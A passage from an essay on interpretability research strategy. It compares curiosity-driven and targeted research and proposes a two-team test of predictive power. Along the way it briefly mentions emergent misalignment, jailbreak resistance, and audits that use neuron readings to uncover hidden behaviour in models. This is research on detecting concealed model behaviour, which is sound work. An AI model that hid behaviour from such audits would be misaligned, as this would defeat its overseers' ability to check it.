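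0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.01 × 200 = 2

Curiosity-driven research has twice the expected value, but each project has only a 1% chance of succeeding, so the chance that 20 projects all fail is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Someone comparing 20 projects of each kind would probably conclude that curiosity-driven research was a waste of time. For the same reason, DeepMind's disappointing year with SAEs is weak evidence against curiosity-driven research, although it is better evidence that reconstruction error was a poor guide.

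The kind of result matters more than the number of results. The strongest evidence for DeepMind's side would be a general claim that began as the diagnosis of one failure and then correctly predicted how other developers' models would behave. The persona account of emergent misalignment comes closest so far, though its success has been mixed across models and datasets. DeepMind's case would also be stronger if simple methods continued to match elaborate ones as models became more capable.

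Gao's position would be stronger if researchers could extend circuits from specially trained sparse models to ordinary ones, and then use them to predict a failure that nobody had thought to test for. Ngo's argument would need a discovery that a two-week deadline would have prevented, with important uses that nobody could have named in advance. The Assistant axis is close to an example, but its use in resisting jailbreaks became clear within months.

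A direct comparison would be more informative than waiting for such cases. Researchers could give the same new failures to two teams. One could use only prompting, probes and steering, while the other could also use the products of ambitious research. Each team would predict how the model would behave on unfamiliar inputs, and then whether the same failure would occur in a second model. Shone and Dunlap's audits came close to testing the first kind of prediction, and neuron readings did help the auditor identify hidden behaviour. But the auditor didn't have to explain why a model would behave as predicted, and nobody checked whether the answers held for any other model.
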